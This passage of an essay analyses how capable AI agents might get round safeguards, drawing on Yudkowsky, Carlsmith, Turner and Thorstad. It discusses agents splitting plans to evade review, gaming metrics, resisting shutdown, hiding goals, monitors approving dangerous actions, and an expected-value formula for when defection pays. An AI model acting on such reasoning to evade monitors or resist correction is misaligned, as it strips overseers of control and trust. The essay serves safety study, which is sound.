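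The amateur should also interpret surprising moves differently depending on which system plays them. If RandomBlue plays a move that seemed very unlikely, the move is probably a blunder. If Deep Blue plays the same move, the amateur has probably missed something, because Deep Blue rated that move above the one the amateur thought best.

Someone reading an AI agent's logs has to judge whether an action that seems pointless is a mistake or part of a plan they haven't understood. Surprise alone isn't enough to tell, because a program less competent than people can still surprise them if it searches options they find hard to think about. A strange action suggests a hidden plan only if the system's strange actions in that kind of work have tended to succeed.

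Predicting the winner also requires knowing who is stronger. It would have been much easier to forecast that Deep Blue would beat an amateur than that it would beat Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had won their 1996 match by four points to two, and Deep Blue won only two of the six games in 1997.

This reasoning also requires knowing the agent's goal. If an agent's past actions all led to one easily described result, an observer might guess that this result is its goal and expect similar actions in future. But the guess can be wrong. After the cloud computing agent's honest year, "cuts the bill" and "cuts the bill with the reviewer's consent" would fit its record equally well, but the two goals would lead to different behaviour once it notices that it can split a change. People can sometimes recognise sensible means without knowing the goal. Someone who found superconducting cables in an alien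 machine could guess that they carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

### Options that people can't list

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program such as Deep Blue is uncontainable within a game of chess but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it can't do anything outside the game. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player is containable, because it can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

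These limits hold only while the agent can't act outside the game. An AI agent with an internet connection and a company's passwords has far more options than a chess program, and its developers can't go through them one by one.

People can see a strategy and still not understand why it would work. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a good answer, because they don't know the physics that explains why it works. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can succeed through options that people didn't imagine and wouldn't understand from a glimpse.

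Even a very clever agent can't do everything. Chemists can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold by mixing ordinary reagents. How confidently people can rule something out depends on how well they understand the domain, and they understand chemistry much better than they understand what might persuade a tired employee to approve something.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer starts from the problem that no human can give an example of an option that no human could have thought of. He therefore writes a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. In the second, the humans have more freedom and still get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms, release them next to the colonies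 and kill them, usually before they have eaten many ants.

The ants would think this worse than having no humans around at all. But they couldn't have predicted it, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they can't grasp the concept of an anteater farm. Conitzer contrasts this with the usual stories about AI going wrong, in which the disaster looks obvious in hindsight. He thinks people facing a superintelligence might never be able to understand what had happened to them.

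A later memoir proposes allowing the humans only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading an ant away from the colony. When a fungus arrives, the humans identify it and lead infected ants away, but they can't use a fungicide because the ants couldn't understand it, and many colonies collapse. The restriction rules out both anteater farms and the fungicide. It may not even prevent abuse, since the humans could lead healthy ants towards an anteater so that they can kill the anteater at the last moment.

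Conitzer assumes a gap as wide as that between humans and ants, and he suspects that many people working on alignment have something less extreme in mind. The comparison may also be too pessimistic about people, who can use language to define new concepts. A reader who had never heard of an anteater farm can understand the idea from one sentence. So there is probably a wide range of capability levels at which an AI would have options that nobody had thought of but that people could understand if someone explained them honestly.

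### A route found and a route not found

For an analyst checking a safeguard, all this leads to a one-sided inference. Let *A* be the plans the analyst can think of, let *B* be the plans the system can think of, and let *U* measure how well a plan serves the system's goal. If the system can think of everything the analyst can, then *A* lies inside *B*, and

max *U* over *B* ≥ max *U* over *A*

The system could therefore do at least as well as the analyst's best plan. If the analyst finds a way round the safeguard, a more capable system can find one too. Even if the analyst finds none, the system may think of one that the analyst could not.

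Even the positive half holds only if the system is more capable in the respect that matters. A model could be much better than the analyst at mathematics and still not know that the company's auditors take August off.

The negative half is weak for the same reason that cryptography is harder than bridge building. An engineer only has to show that a design works, while a cryptographer has to show that no attack does, including attacks the cryptographer can't think of. Competent engineers usually succeed in designing a good bridge, but most new ciphers turn out to be insecure. Schneier points out that anyone can devise a cipher they can't break themselves, so when people vouch for a system, he asks what they have broken.

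A story on Arbital shows how a careful person can miss an attack. A builder protects a machine with a password. He proves mathematically that the machine will act only on the correct password and can reply only "Yep" or "Nope". Then he puts it in a fortress, in a room that takes twelve keys to open. But the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. With 95 possible characters, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible passwords of 20 characters. Someone who can measure the delays can find the characters one at a time, comparing at most 20 × 95 = 1,900 possibilities, though with many repetitions to average out the noise. The builder's proofs are correct, but they cover only the content of the replies, and the password leaks through their timing.

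More ordinary testing wouldn't have helped much. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the security expert Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input. It has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs every second wouldn't turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understood the program might still find one. Coral says the presence of an enemy matters less than the presence of optimisation, where something selects for strange results instead of leaving them to chance. The comparison with cryptography can therefore apply to an AI that has no ill will towards anyone.

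When human testers search a safeguard for holes and find none, the result can provide real reassurance about a system roughly as able as they are, but almost none about one that is far more able. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the safeguard has a hole the system could use. If the system is about as able as the testers, they might find such a hole 80% of the time, and a search that finds nothing would then lower the chance to about 17%. If the system is far more able, the hole may depend on ideas the testers don't have. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 49%.

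### Patching one hole at a time

When analysts find a loophole, their natural response is to forbid that particular behaviour. Suppose a library puts an AI system in charge of lending and tells it to maximise the number of loans. At first it recommends good books, and a novel kept for the typical three weeks counts as one loan. Then it starts renewing every book every day, because each renewal counts as another loan. The librarians add a rule against this, then a second rule and a third.

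| Rule the librarians add | What the system does next | Loans from one reader in 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Renews the novel daily | 21 |
| Renewals don't count | Makes the loan last one day, so that the reader borrows the novel again each morning | 21 |
| The same title on the same card counts once a month | Has the novel bound as 21 booklets, each with its own title | 21 |
| Parts of one work count as one title | Goes back to recommending good books | 1 |

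Everything seems fine after the third rule, but if the system later gains the ability to issue library cards, it can give the reader 21 of them, and the count goes back to 21.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. The system chooses the plan with the highest score *U*. Its designers dislike the result and subtract a penalty *P* for plans of that kind, so the system now chooses the plan that maximises *U* − *P*. Whatever gave the old plan a high score (here, counting one reading many times) usually gives similar plans a high score too. If the penalty doesn't cover all of them, the system is likely to choose the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the uncovered plan closest to the forbidden one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the new strategy may be just as dangerous as the old one.

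People do this too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that care only about the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that it looks for another answer when one is blocked. Second, the domain must contain too many similar options for anyone to check them all. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because designers who forbid the centre square can confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value, like the librarians, who wanted people to enjoy reading but had no formula for that. Chess programmers don't need endless patches, because the rules define checkmate completely.

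Arbital suggests listing what the system may do instead of what it may not. The library system, for example, could be free to recommend, order and shelve books but have to ask before doing anything else. It would then never have bound the booklets. But it would also have to ask before lending garden tools, which the librarians might have loved, so this approach has a smaller version of the drawback the ants faced when they banned fungicide.

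Christiano agreed in the comments that the problem was real, but he took it as a reason not to design an advanced AI to maximise one thing and then add exceptions. He thought that approach looked "totally doomed" and that nobody sensible would use it. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano hoped to avoid such maximisation by building systems that do what a person would approve of. Yudkowsky expected that these systems, once specified in enough detail, would turn out to be maximisers too.

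### Designs that don't depend on outwitting the AI

Yudkowsky drew two practical conclusions from this. The first is that people shouldn't rely on outwitting a system more capable than they are. Cryptographers count it as a success when they make someone's files so hard to read over the internet that a government has to send a burglar instead. According to Arbital, nobody can stop a superintelligence from achieving its goals, and even if someone could, it would be very hard to know that they had. The best chance would be a system that can send only 20 bits, which allows about a million messages, but even then its hardware might leak information in a way nobody had considered.

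The other conclusion is the Omni Test, from Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. It asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. The AI should still avoid catastrophe, either because it remains aligned or because it fails safely. The library system doesn't pass because, with unlimited power and nothing to maximise except loans, it might make everyone on Earth borrow and return books all day.

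The reasoning behind the test is that a system that fails it may already be searching for something its designers hope it won't find, in which case they are running a computation that will hurt them if it succeeds. Arbital compares this to a space probe whose software crashes when seven planets line up. NASA's engineers would fix the software without working out how likely that is, because it should never crash.

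With this test, designers also don't have to guess how capable the system will become. In the dialogue about security, the author describes being told that an AI was unlikely to improve quickly overnight. The author replied that the design shouldn't depend on this. Developers could measure the improvement, the author said, and have the system suspend itself if it improved by more than a set amount, until a programmer had checked it.

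To apply the Omni Test, though, designers have to know what the system is aiming for. New researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) practised on programs whose aims could be read from the code. Each had to write a short program that would do something useful on a computer with unlimited power or, if that seemed too hard, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. Language model developers have no such code to read, because training sets the model's aims indirectly, and they can't give the model unlimited power to find out. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a proposed design than for certifying a finished model.

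### When raising the cost is enough

The obvious objection is that no real system is omnipotent, and that a safeguard can work without being unbeatable if it makes bad behaviour cost more than it gains. This is a good objection, and the cloud computing agent shows how good. The agent could save $60,000 a month by splitting its plan, or ask the reviewer and have a 70% chance of approval. Suppose the company adds a monitor that catches a split plan with probability *d*. When it does, the company reverses the changes and withdraws permissions that would have saved another $60,000. Splitting then pays only if

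60,000(1 − *d*) − 60,000*d* > 0.7 × 60,000

This is true only when *d* is below 15%, so a monitor that catches one split plan in six would remove the incentive. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues, in two of its deliberately unhedged theses, that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

But the monitor's success rate depends on the agent. If next year's model can split plans so that the monitor catches only 5% of them, splitting is worth $54,000 and asking is worth $42,000, so the model again has an incentive to split. The penalty also has to remain enforceable, which it would not be against a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Detection also requires people to recognise the harm when they see it, and the ants could have watched the anteaters arrive all day without detecting the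 farm.

The advice not to rely on outwitting the system is too strict for today's agents if it rules out monitors that a superintelligence could beat. It becomes more persuasive as the gap in ability grows, and the company can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next. It also matters how much harm a failure would do, and Arbital accepts that the makers of a word processor can reasonably leave an exotic bug until a customer complains.

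A weaker form of the Omni Test holds despite the objection. A system that fails the test may be safe to use, as the library's probably is, but its safety depends on the limits of its abilities, and someone has to keep checking that those limits hold.

### Caution about ability and caution about motive

Assuming a system is extremely capable is different from assuming it is hostile. The library can be cautious about the system's ability by expecting it to find any trick that raises the number of loans. To be cautious about its motives, the library would have to consider that training might have given the system a different aim, and that the system might lend books only to keep the librarians happy.

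This distinction underlies Christiano's objection that Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset defended only the first kind of caution. He expected most serious people to agree that training a system for one goal could produce a system that pursues another, but he doubted that this problem resembles defending against an intelligent attacker.

Yudkowsky replied that most obvious training methods would produce a gap between the intended goal and the learned one. Even a system trained to play Go at first optimises only something related to Go. After more work, its target comes close enough to winning that it does win, but Go is a closed world, and a richer one leaves far more room for error. He gave two reasons for the resemblance to security. An advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pretend to have the right one. And developers who have fixed every difference they noticed between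 the two goals, like programmers who have fixed every hole they knew about, don't know what remains.

The second reason seems right whether or not the system is hostile, and it justifies the same habit of inviting outsiders to look for mistakes. The first depends on how often training produces a hostile system. The one-sided inference can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it concerns only what a system could do.

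Christiano also had a practical reason for not putting the security mindset first. Many approaches to controlling AI had more ordinary defects, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run. He preferred to fix those first and become more conservative once people understood which approaches could work at all, and he guessed that this order would also have been right in the early days of cryptography. The arguments for the opposite order seemed to him to rely on implausible claims about future AI progress, especially about how suddenly it would come. He wrote this years before companies sold AI agents. Those companies now have methods of training and supervising AI that are cheap enough to use every day, so by Christiano's standard the case for being conservative is now much stronger.

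## When would a system have reason to work around people?

An AI agent that can work around its overseers still needs a reason to do so. In the examples so far, the reason came from the task, since splitting a plan cut the computing bill and daily renewals raised the number of loans. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any task would supply some of the same reasons. He expected all advanced AI systems to have a few "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might hold back. For example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but few people would say they have a drive to file them.

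### Why different goals call for the same means

As part of his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom predicts that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means help with so many final goals. Continued operation is the simplest case. The computing agent can cut next year's bill only if it is still running then, so it has some reason to stay switched on even if it places no value on its own existence.

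The agent also has some reason to keep its present goal. If the company retrained it to care more about reliability, it would keep more standby servers, which would be worse by its present goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software agents, because they can copy themselves. The agent needn't protect any particular copy as long as another with the same goal carries on the work.

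Resources also help with most goals, and Bostrom argues that they help even with modest ones. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Better technology and better reasoning are useful for similar reasons.

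Bostrom also describes many exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others can trust it, for example by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting its partners verify this. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent. Gathering resources may use up more than it brings in, especially if the agent lacks advanced technology or its competitors already hold the resources. Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, that an AI would colonise as much of the universe as it can reach, is about a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

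The thesis therefore implies that many agents have some reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources, but they have to weigh it against other reasons. The computing agent would find wider permissions useful, but it might lose the ones it has if the company caught it taking more.

### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that people often leave this step vague, as he did in earlier work. The second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, published in 2025, sets out what must be true before an AI would "go rogue", meaning try to gain or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He sorts these conditions into agency, motivation and incentives.

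To meet the agency conditions, the AI must be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry one out. A plan must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, since a language model may be able to plan without having planned what it writes next. The AI must stick to the plan long enough to finish it. Its search must also find a rogue plan, which requires it to understand its situation well enough to see what power it could get and what it could use that power for.

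The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about what happens in the world, and does so over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code wouldn't have time to steal a data centre, even if having one might help it do better.

The incentive condition is that going rogue must be the AI's best option overall, given everything it cares about.

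An analyst can use these conditions to look for where a frightening scenario would fail. Suppose the computing agent has to spread its twelve changes over twelve weeks, starts each week with no memory of the last, and keeps no notes. It could think of the scheme every week and still never complete it.

Carlsmith expects most of the agency and motivation conditions to hold by default, because AI companies are trying to build systems that can run a week-long project or help a business grow, and such systems have to plan and care about results. He is less sure about long time horizons, since many useful tasks are short, though an AI could acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, developers might train it to be harmless and find that it also wants to minimise harm in the distant future. He finds it much less clear whether the incentive condition will hold, even for superintelligent agents.

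### The employee who considers stealing

Carlsmith analyses an AI's incentives by comparing its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system.

If she does nothing, she keeps her job, and how much she values that outcome depends on how happy she is there. If she tries to steal, she thinks she has an even chance of succeeding. Success would bring her about $10 million, but she would have to move to another country and live under a false identity, so the money would be worth less to her than it would be at home. She may also dislike the lying and stealing themselves. Failure could mean that the hack doesn't work and nobody notices, or that the police arrest her.

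Carlsmith calls the employee's contentment with her job "satisfaction", her desire for the money "ambition", her dislike of what she would have to do to get it "inhibition", and her dislike of failing "failure aversion". The company could influence all of these, or her chance of success. It could pay her more, hire people with stronger scruples or improve its security.

Societies usually do several of these things at once. Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and shops still lock the till. Carlsmith calls the first approach motivation control and the second option control, and thinks that AI safety research has concentrated too much on extreme versions of each. People try to build an AI they could trust with any amount of power, or look for safeguards that would hold however bad its motives were, though nobody applies either standard to employees.

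### How good must the odds be?

Carlsmith draws this choice as a diagram. It can also be written as a formula, which is a simplification that doesn't appear in his essay. Let *S* be the value of complying, *A* the pay-off from successful defection, *I* the cost to the agent of what it must do along the way, *F* the value of failing, and *p* the chance of success. All the values are measured by what the agent itself cares about. Defection pays when

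*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

If success is better for the agent than failure, this is the same as

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*A* − *I* − *F*)

If *S* = 10, *A* = 30, *I* = 5 and *F* = −50, the threshold is 60/75, so the agent should defect only if its chance of success is above 80%. With these values, Carlsmith's employee would stay at her desk, because her chance is only 50%. The next table keeps *A* and *I* the same and changes *S* or *F*.

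| Situation | *S* | *F* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | −50 | 80% |
| Complying is worth nothing | 0 | −50 | 67% |
| Complying is worth twice as much | 20 | −50 | 93% |
| Complying is worth as much as successful defection | 25 | −50 | Defection never pays |
| Failure is ten times as bad | 10 | −500 | 97% |
| Failure is neither good nor bad | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| Failure leaves the agent as well off as complying | 10 | 10 | Any chance at all |

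The last row is the most worrying for anyone supervising software. If an agent can try something, fail unnoticed and go back to work, it has nothing to lose, so even a plan with a 1% chance of success is worth trying. Good logs can therefore be useful even when they don't prevent anything, because they give the agent something to lose if it fails.

A harsher penalty raises the threshold but never quite to 100%, so it can't deter an agent that is certain of success. Raising *S* can deter even that agent, once complying is worth as much as *A* − *I*. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* can be read as proposing this. It argues that some unintended preferences take developers very few resources to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Its leading candidate is an AI that wants high scores and doesn't much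 mind whether it influences anything else. Developers could give it the scores, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously and the scores don't make it less useful or more ambitious.

The same formula applies to the monitor that watched for split plans. With the figures in that example, the threshold for an agent without scruples is 85%, so catching more than 15% of split plans was enough.

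The formula assumes the agent weighs everything on one scale, but some agents might refuse to deceive anyone whatever the gain. It counts the drawbacks of the path only when the agent succeeds, so *F* has to include any discomfort about having lied and failed. *p* is the agent's own estimate, which could be wrong. An overconfident agent would defect too early and fail, which might give its developers a useful warning.

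### When success is almost certain

Much of the classic literature, including Bostrom's takeover scenario, concerns an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version of this advantage, in which a superintelligent agent could take over the world very easily and by many routes. He points out that this removes most of the terms from the comparison.

Failure hardly matters, because it almost never happens. Inhibitions about the route also matter much less, because an agent with many routes can probably find one it doesn't mind. An agent that hates lying, for example, may be able to succeed without it. Suppose *p* rises to 0.99 and the least objectionable route has a cost of 1 instead of 5. With the other starting values unchanged, defection is now worth 0.99 × 29 − 0.01 × 50, or about 28.2. Complying is worth 25, which had been enough to rule out defection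 altogether but is now the lower value.

The choice then depends roughly on whether *A* exceeds *S*. A weak form of instrumental convergence is enough, because the agent only has to value having taken over the world slightly more than its best alternative. This explains why early writers could say so little about an AI's other motives and still reach an alarming conclusion.

But having many routes only helps the agent avoid the particular routes it objects to. If it objects to people losing control of their future, every route leads to the outcome it objects to. That objection lowers *A* itself, perhaps to below zero. An AI that merely dislikes hacking and an AI that doesn't want to rule anyone may behave alike today, but only the second has a reason to turn down an easy takeover that involves no hacking.

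Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI progress were very fast. By the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already have spent a lot of effort on cybersecurity and monitoring, partly with this system in mind, and rival projects would have strong systems of their own. But this protection depends on the other AIs. If an AI that monitors a second one decides to approve actions it recognises as dangerous, the company has two unsafe AIs and no warning about either. Carlsmith therefore expects that, even if no single AI can take over alone, humanity's position will probably come to depend on its AIs not seeking power, or on continuing efforts to limit what they can do.

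*Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author, suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI that could take over would probably refuse, but one with little chance of taking over may have no better option.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a mathematical basis for instrumental convergence. They derived a tendency to seek power from the structure of the choices an agent faces, whereas critics had suggested that worries about power-seeking came from imagining AIs as people.

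In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall that leads to two rooms, and it can settle permanently in either one. Its goal concerns only where it ends up.

Suppose its goal assigns the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three possible endings, which gives six possible goals. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them. In the other four, one of the rooms does, so going right is best. If the hall led to 99 rooms, shutting down would be best for only one goal in a hundred.

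To define "most goals", Turner and colleagues take any goal, reassign its values to the different states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action. If the options on the right include a relabelled copy of the options on the left, at least as many of these goals favour going right as going left. The count gives each goal equal weight, although Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. It therefore doesn't measure how often training produces an agent that avoids shutdown.

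The paper applies a version of this reasoning to the video game *Pac-Man*, replacing the usual score with goals in which any final state of the game could be the one the agent values most. The agent can reach only one final state if a ghost catches it at once, but thousands if it stays alive. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's actual score.

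"Power" is also a technical term here, meaning how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each final state has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can expect 1/2, since it has no choice. An agent in the hall can expect 2/3, since it can choose the better of two rooms, and a third room would raise this to 3/4. Going right therefore counts as seeking power, even though nobody else is in the building.

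An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. The theorem covers agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaces perfect choice with the much more realistic assumption that changing the agent's target can redirect its decisions.

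Turner and colleagues did not prove that optimal agents would harm people. They conjectured that far-sighted ones would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and acknowledged that they didn't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks arguments for catastrophic risk skip several steps here. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims. The weakest is that some things, such as power, would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. The strongest is that agents would pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

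Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. In the formula, the weakest claim establishes only that *A* is positive. Someone who wants to show that an AI would take over must also address *I*, *F*, *p* and *S*.

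Thorstad adds that misalignment alone doesn't imply catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but quite safe. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that this loss seemed worth it.

This is a strong objection to any argument that goes straight from "power is useful" to "the AI will take power". It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which makes much the same point about incentives. Appealing to a decisive strategic advantage doesn't answer the objection, since Thorstad already supposes that he could get away with the robbery. His scruples still stop him because they are about what robbery does to others, and an AI without such scruples would have no similar reason to stop.

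One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem itself is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. If an AI were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but not why it was trying. The best reply is that an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. The computing agent might do so merely to keep cutting the bill, and people would then have lost their means of correcting it. This is a real loss of control, but its extent depends on what the agent has to do to stay on, which might only be to remain useful. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

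Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose that going left leads to a large network of states instead of shutdown. The agent can never leave this network, and does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. In the small example, a Dreamland of ten states would contain ten of the twelve possible endings, so going there would be best for five-sixths of the reshuffled goals. If this count predicts what an agent will do, developers can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, but that reply abandons the count, which then no longer shows that the agent would avoid an ordinary shutdown.

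Thorstad is right that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. But Bostrom's older, simpler argument for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on counting. An agent that wants a lower bill can't reduce it while switched off or from Dreamland, so it would have the same reason to avoid both. The theorem is a useful proof that options matter for many possible goals, but Bostrom's argument is a better guide to what an agent with a known goal would do.

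Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents act on the values they have, whatever reshuffled versions of those values might favour. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

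Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how far training tends to miss its target, and in which direction. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. It may well reach that conclusion and not care, since high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. But this shows only that such an AI is possible. Training may be unlikely to produce one, and neither argument can replace evidence about what training does.

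### What a model's refusal shows

Thorstad offers some evidence of this kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

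GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can understand an instruction better than the literal-minded machine in Russell's story. The model recognised that "as quickly as possible" didn't mean "at any cost", and Thorstad points out that it was far from the best model available. Anyone who predicts a disaster from a badly worded request has to explain why the AI would take the wording so literally.

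The model's answer is much weaker evidence of what it would do. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and a model could learn to give them without learning to act on them. Thorstad also named the terrible step outright in the question. An agent at work is more likely to face a series of small choices, such as whether to make one large change or twelve small ones, with nobody to point out what is wrong with the second option.

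Thorstad grants that a misaligned AI might hide its goals, as in the treacherous turn. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model would take drastic steps to reach its goal. If such models refuse in conversation 95% of the time, and safe ones 99% of the time, a refusal lowers our estimate only to about 9.6%, while an enthusiastic yes would change it much more.

Kovarik and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. It would be more informative to give a model a real opportunity to break a rule, without announcing a test, and watch what it does. Researchers have run many experiments of roughly this kind on models newer than GPT-4o, and the results are better evidence than any model's description of itself.

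### The same position with different motives

Taking the AI's viewpoint can also lead to an argument for cooperating. In *Orienting Towards Oversight*, which addresses AIs as well as the people who oversee them, Vojta Kovařík (2026) imagines that aliens had created him with his current values. If the aliens were building a civilisation he thought good but not ideal, he would probably go along with their plans even if he was confident he could take over. If he had to choose without knowing whether he would be a creator or a creation, he would prefer a universe in which created beings don't overthrow their creators.

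Whether he would cooperate, scheme or commit sabotage depends on how his creators behave. If the aliens' favourite pastime was torturing puppies, he would first try to talk them out of it and then, if he expected that to fail, scheme to take over. Even then, he would want the aliens to end up better off by their own standards, as far as he could manage without the puppies suffering. If his own existence was mostly suffering, like that of a cow on a factory farm, he would gladly blow up the factory but wouldn't destroy the world.

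Kovařík also warns AIs against reasoning that begins "as a rational agent, I should..." and ends with a plan to gather resources or preserve their goals. Such reasoning makes sense for an agent that has stable, well-defined goals and tends to maximise them. Many AIs may have no such goals, or may be mistaken about what they value. An agent that single-mindedly pursues a mistaken idea of its own values can do worse than an inconsistent one, like someone who trains for years as a lawyer and then discovers they hate practising law.

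Kovařík acknowledges that it would suit him, as a human, if AIs accepted this argument. When he imagined being an AI, he also kept his own values, including a concern for fairness and for other conscious beings, so it isn't surprising that he would rather cooperate. He accepts that some AIs will have different values and won't be persuaded. He would treat them as adversaries or, preferably, as trading partners.

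The next table uses the formula to show how much depends on these assumptions. Every agent has the same opportunity, with a 95% chance of success, and values complying at 10 and failure at −50. The agents differ only in their other motives.

| The agent's motives | *A* | *I* | Expected value of defecting | Does it defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cares only about its long-term goal | 30 | 0 | 26 | Yes |
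| It also dislikes deceiving people | 30 | 15 | 11.75 | Yes, narrowly |
| It strongly dislikes deceiving people | 30 | 25 | 2.25 | No |
| It cares only about finishing today's task | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | No |
| It wants people to stay in control | −30 | 0 | −31 | No |

If these agents later found a completely reliable route that involved no deception, the agent that strongly dislikes deceiving people would also defect, gaining 30 instead of 10. The agent that cares only about today's task would comply only until someone gave it a longer task. The agent that wants people to stay in control would have no more reason to defect than before.

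## How accurate is imagining another mind, and do role-play and stories improve it?

When Kovařík imagined being an AI, he kept his own values and had no way to check how far that misled him. Researchers who study how people imagine other people can measure such errors by asking someone to predict what a stranger, a spouse or an opponent will do or think, then comparing the prediction with the truth.

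### Predicting decisions in real conflicts

In 1975 an Argentine consortium tried to buy the company that owned 43% of the land in the Falkland Islands, but the British government blocked the sale. Armstrong (2001) suggests in *Role Playing* that Britain didn't foresee how Argentina's generals would respond, and that the generals didn't foresee how Britain would respond when they occupied the islands. The war left both sides worse off than a sale would have.

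The usual advice for predicting another party's decision is to imagine oneself in its position. Green and Armstrong (2011) call this role thinking, and in *Role thinking* they tested it on nine real conflicts. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time. Another 103 students with no special knowledge made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. With only about 200 forecasts, an advantage that small could easily be luck.

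Simulated interaction did much better. In this method, several people play the parties and respond to one another, and their decision is the forecast. Groups of novices who played out the same nine conflicts matched the real decision 60% of the time.

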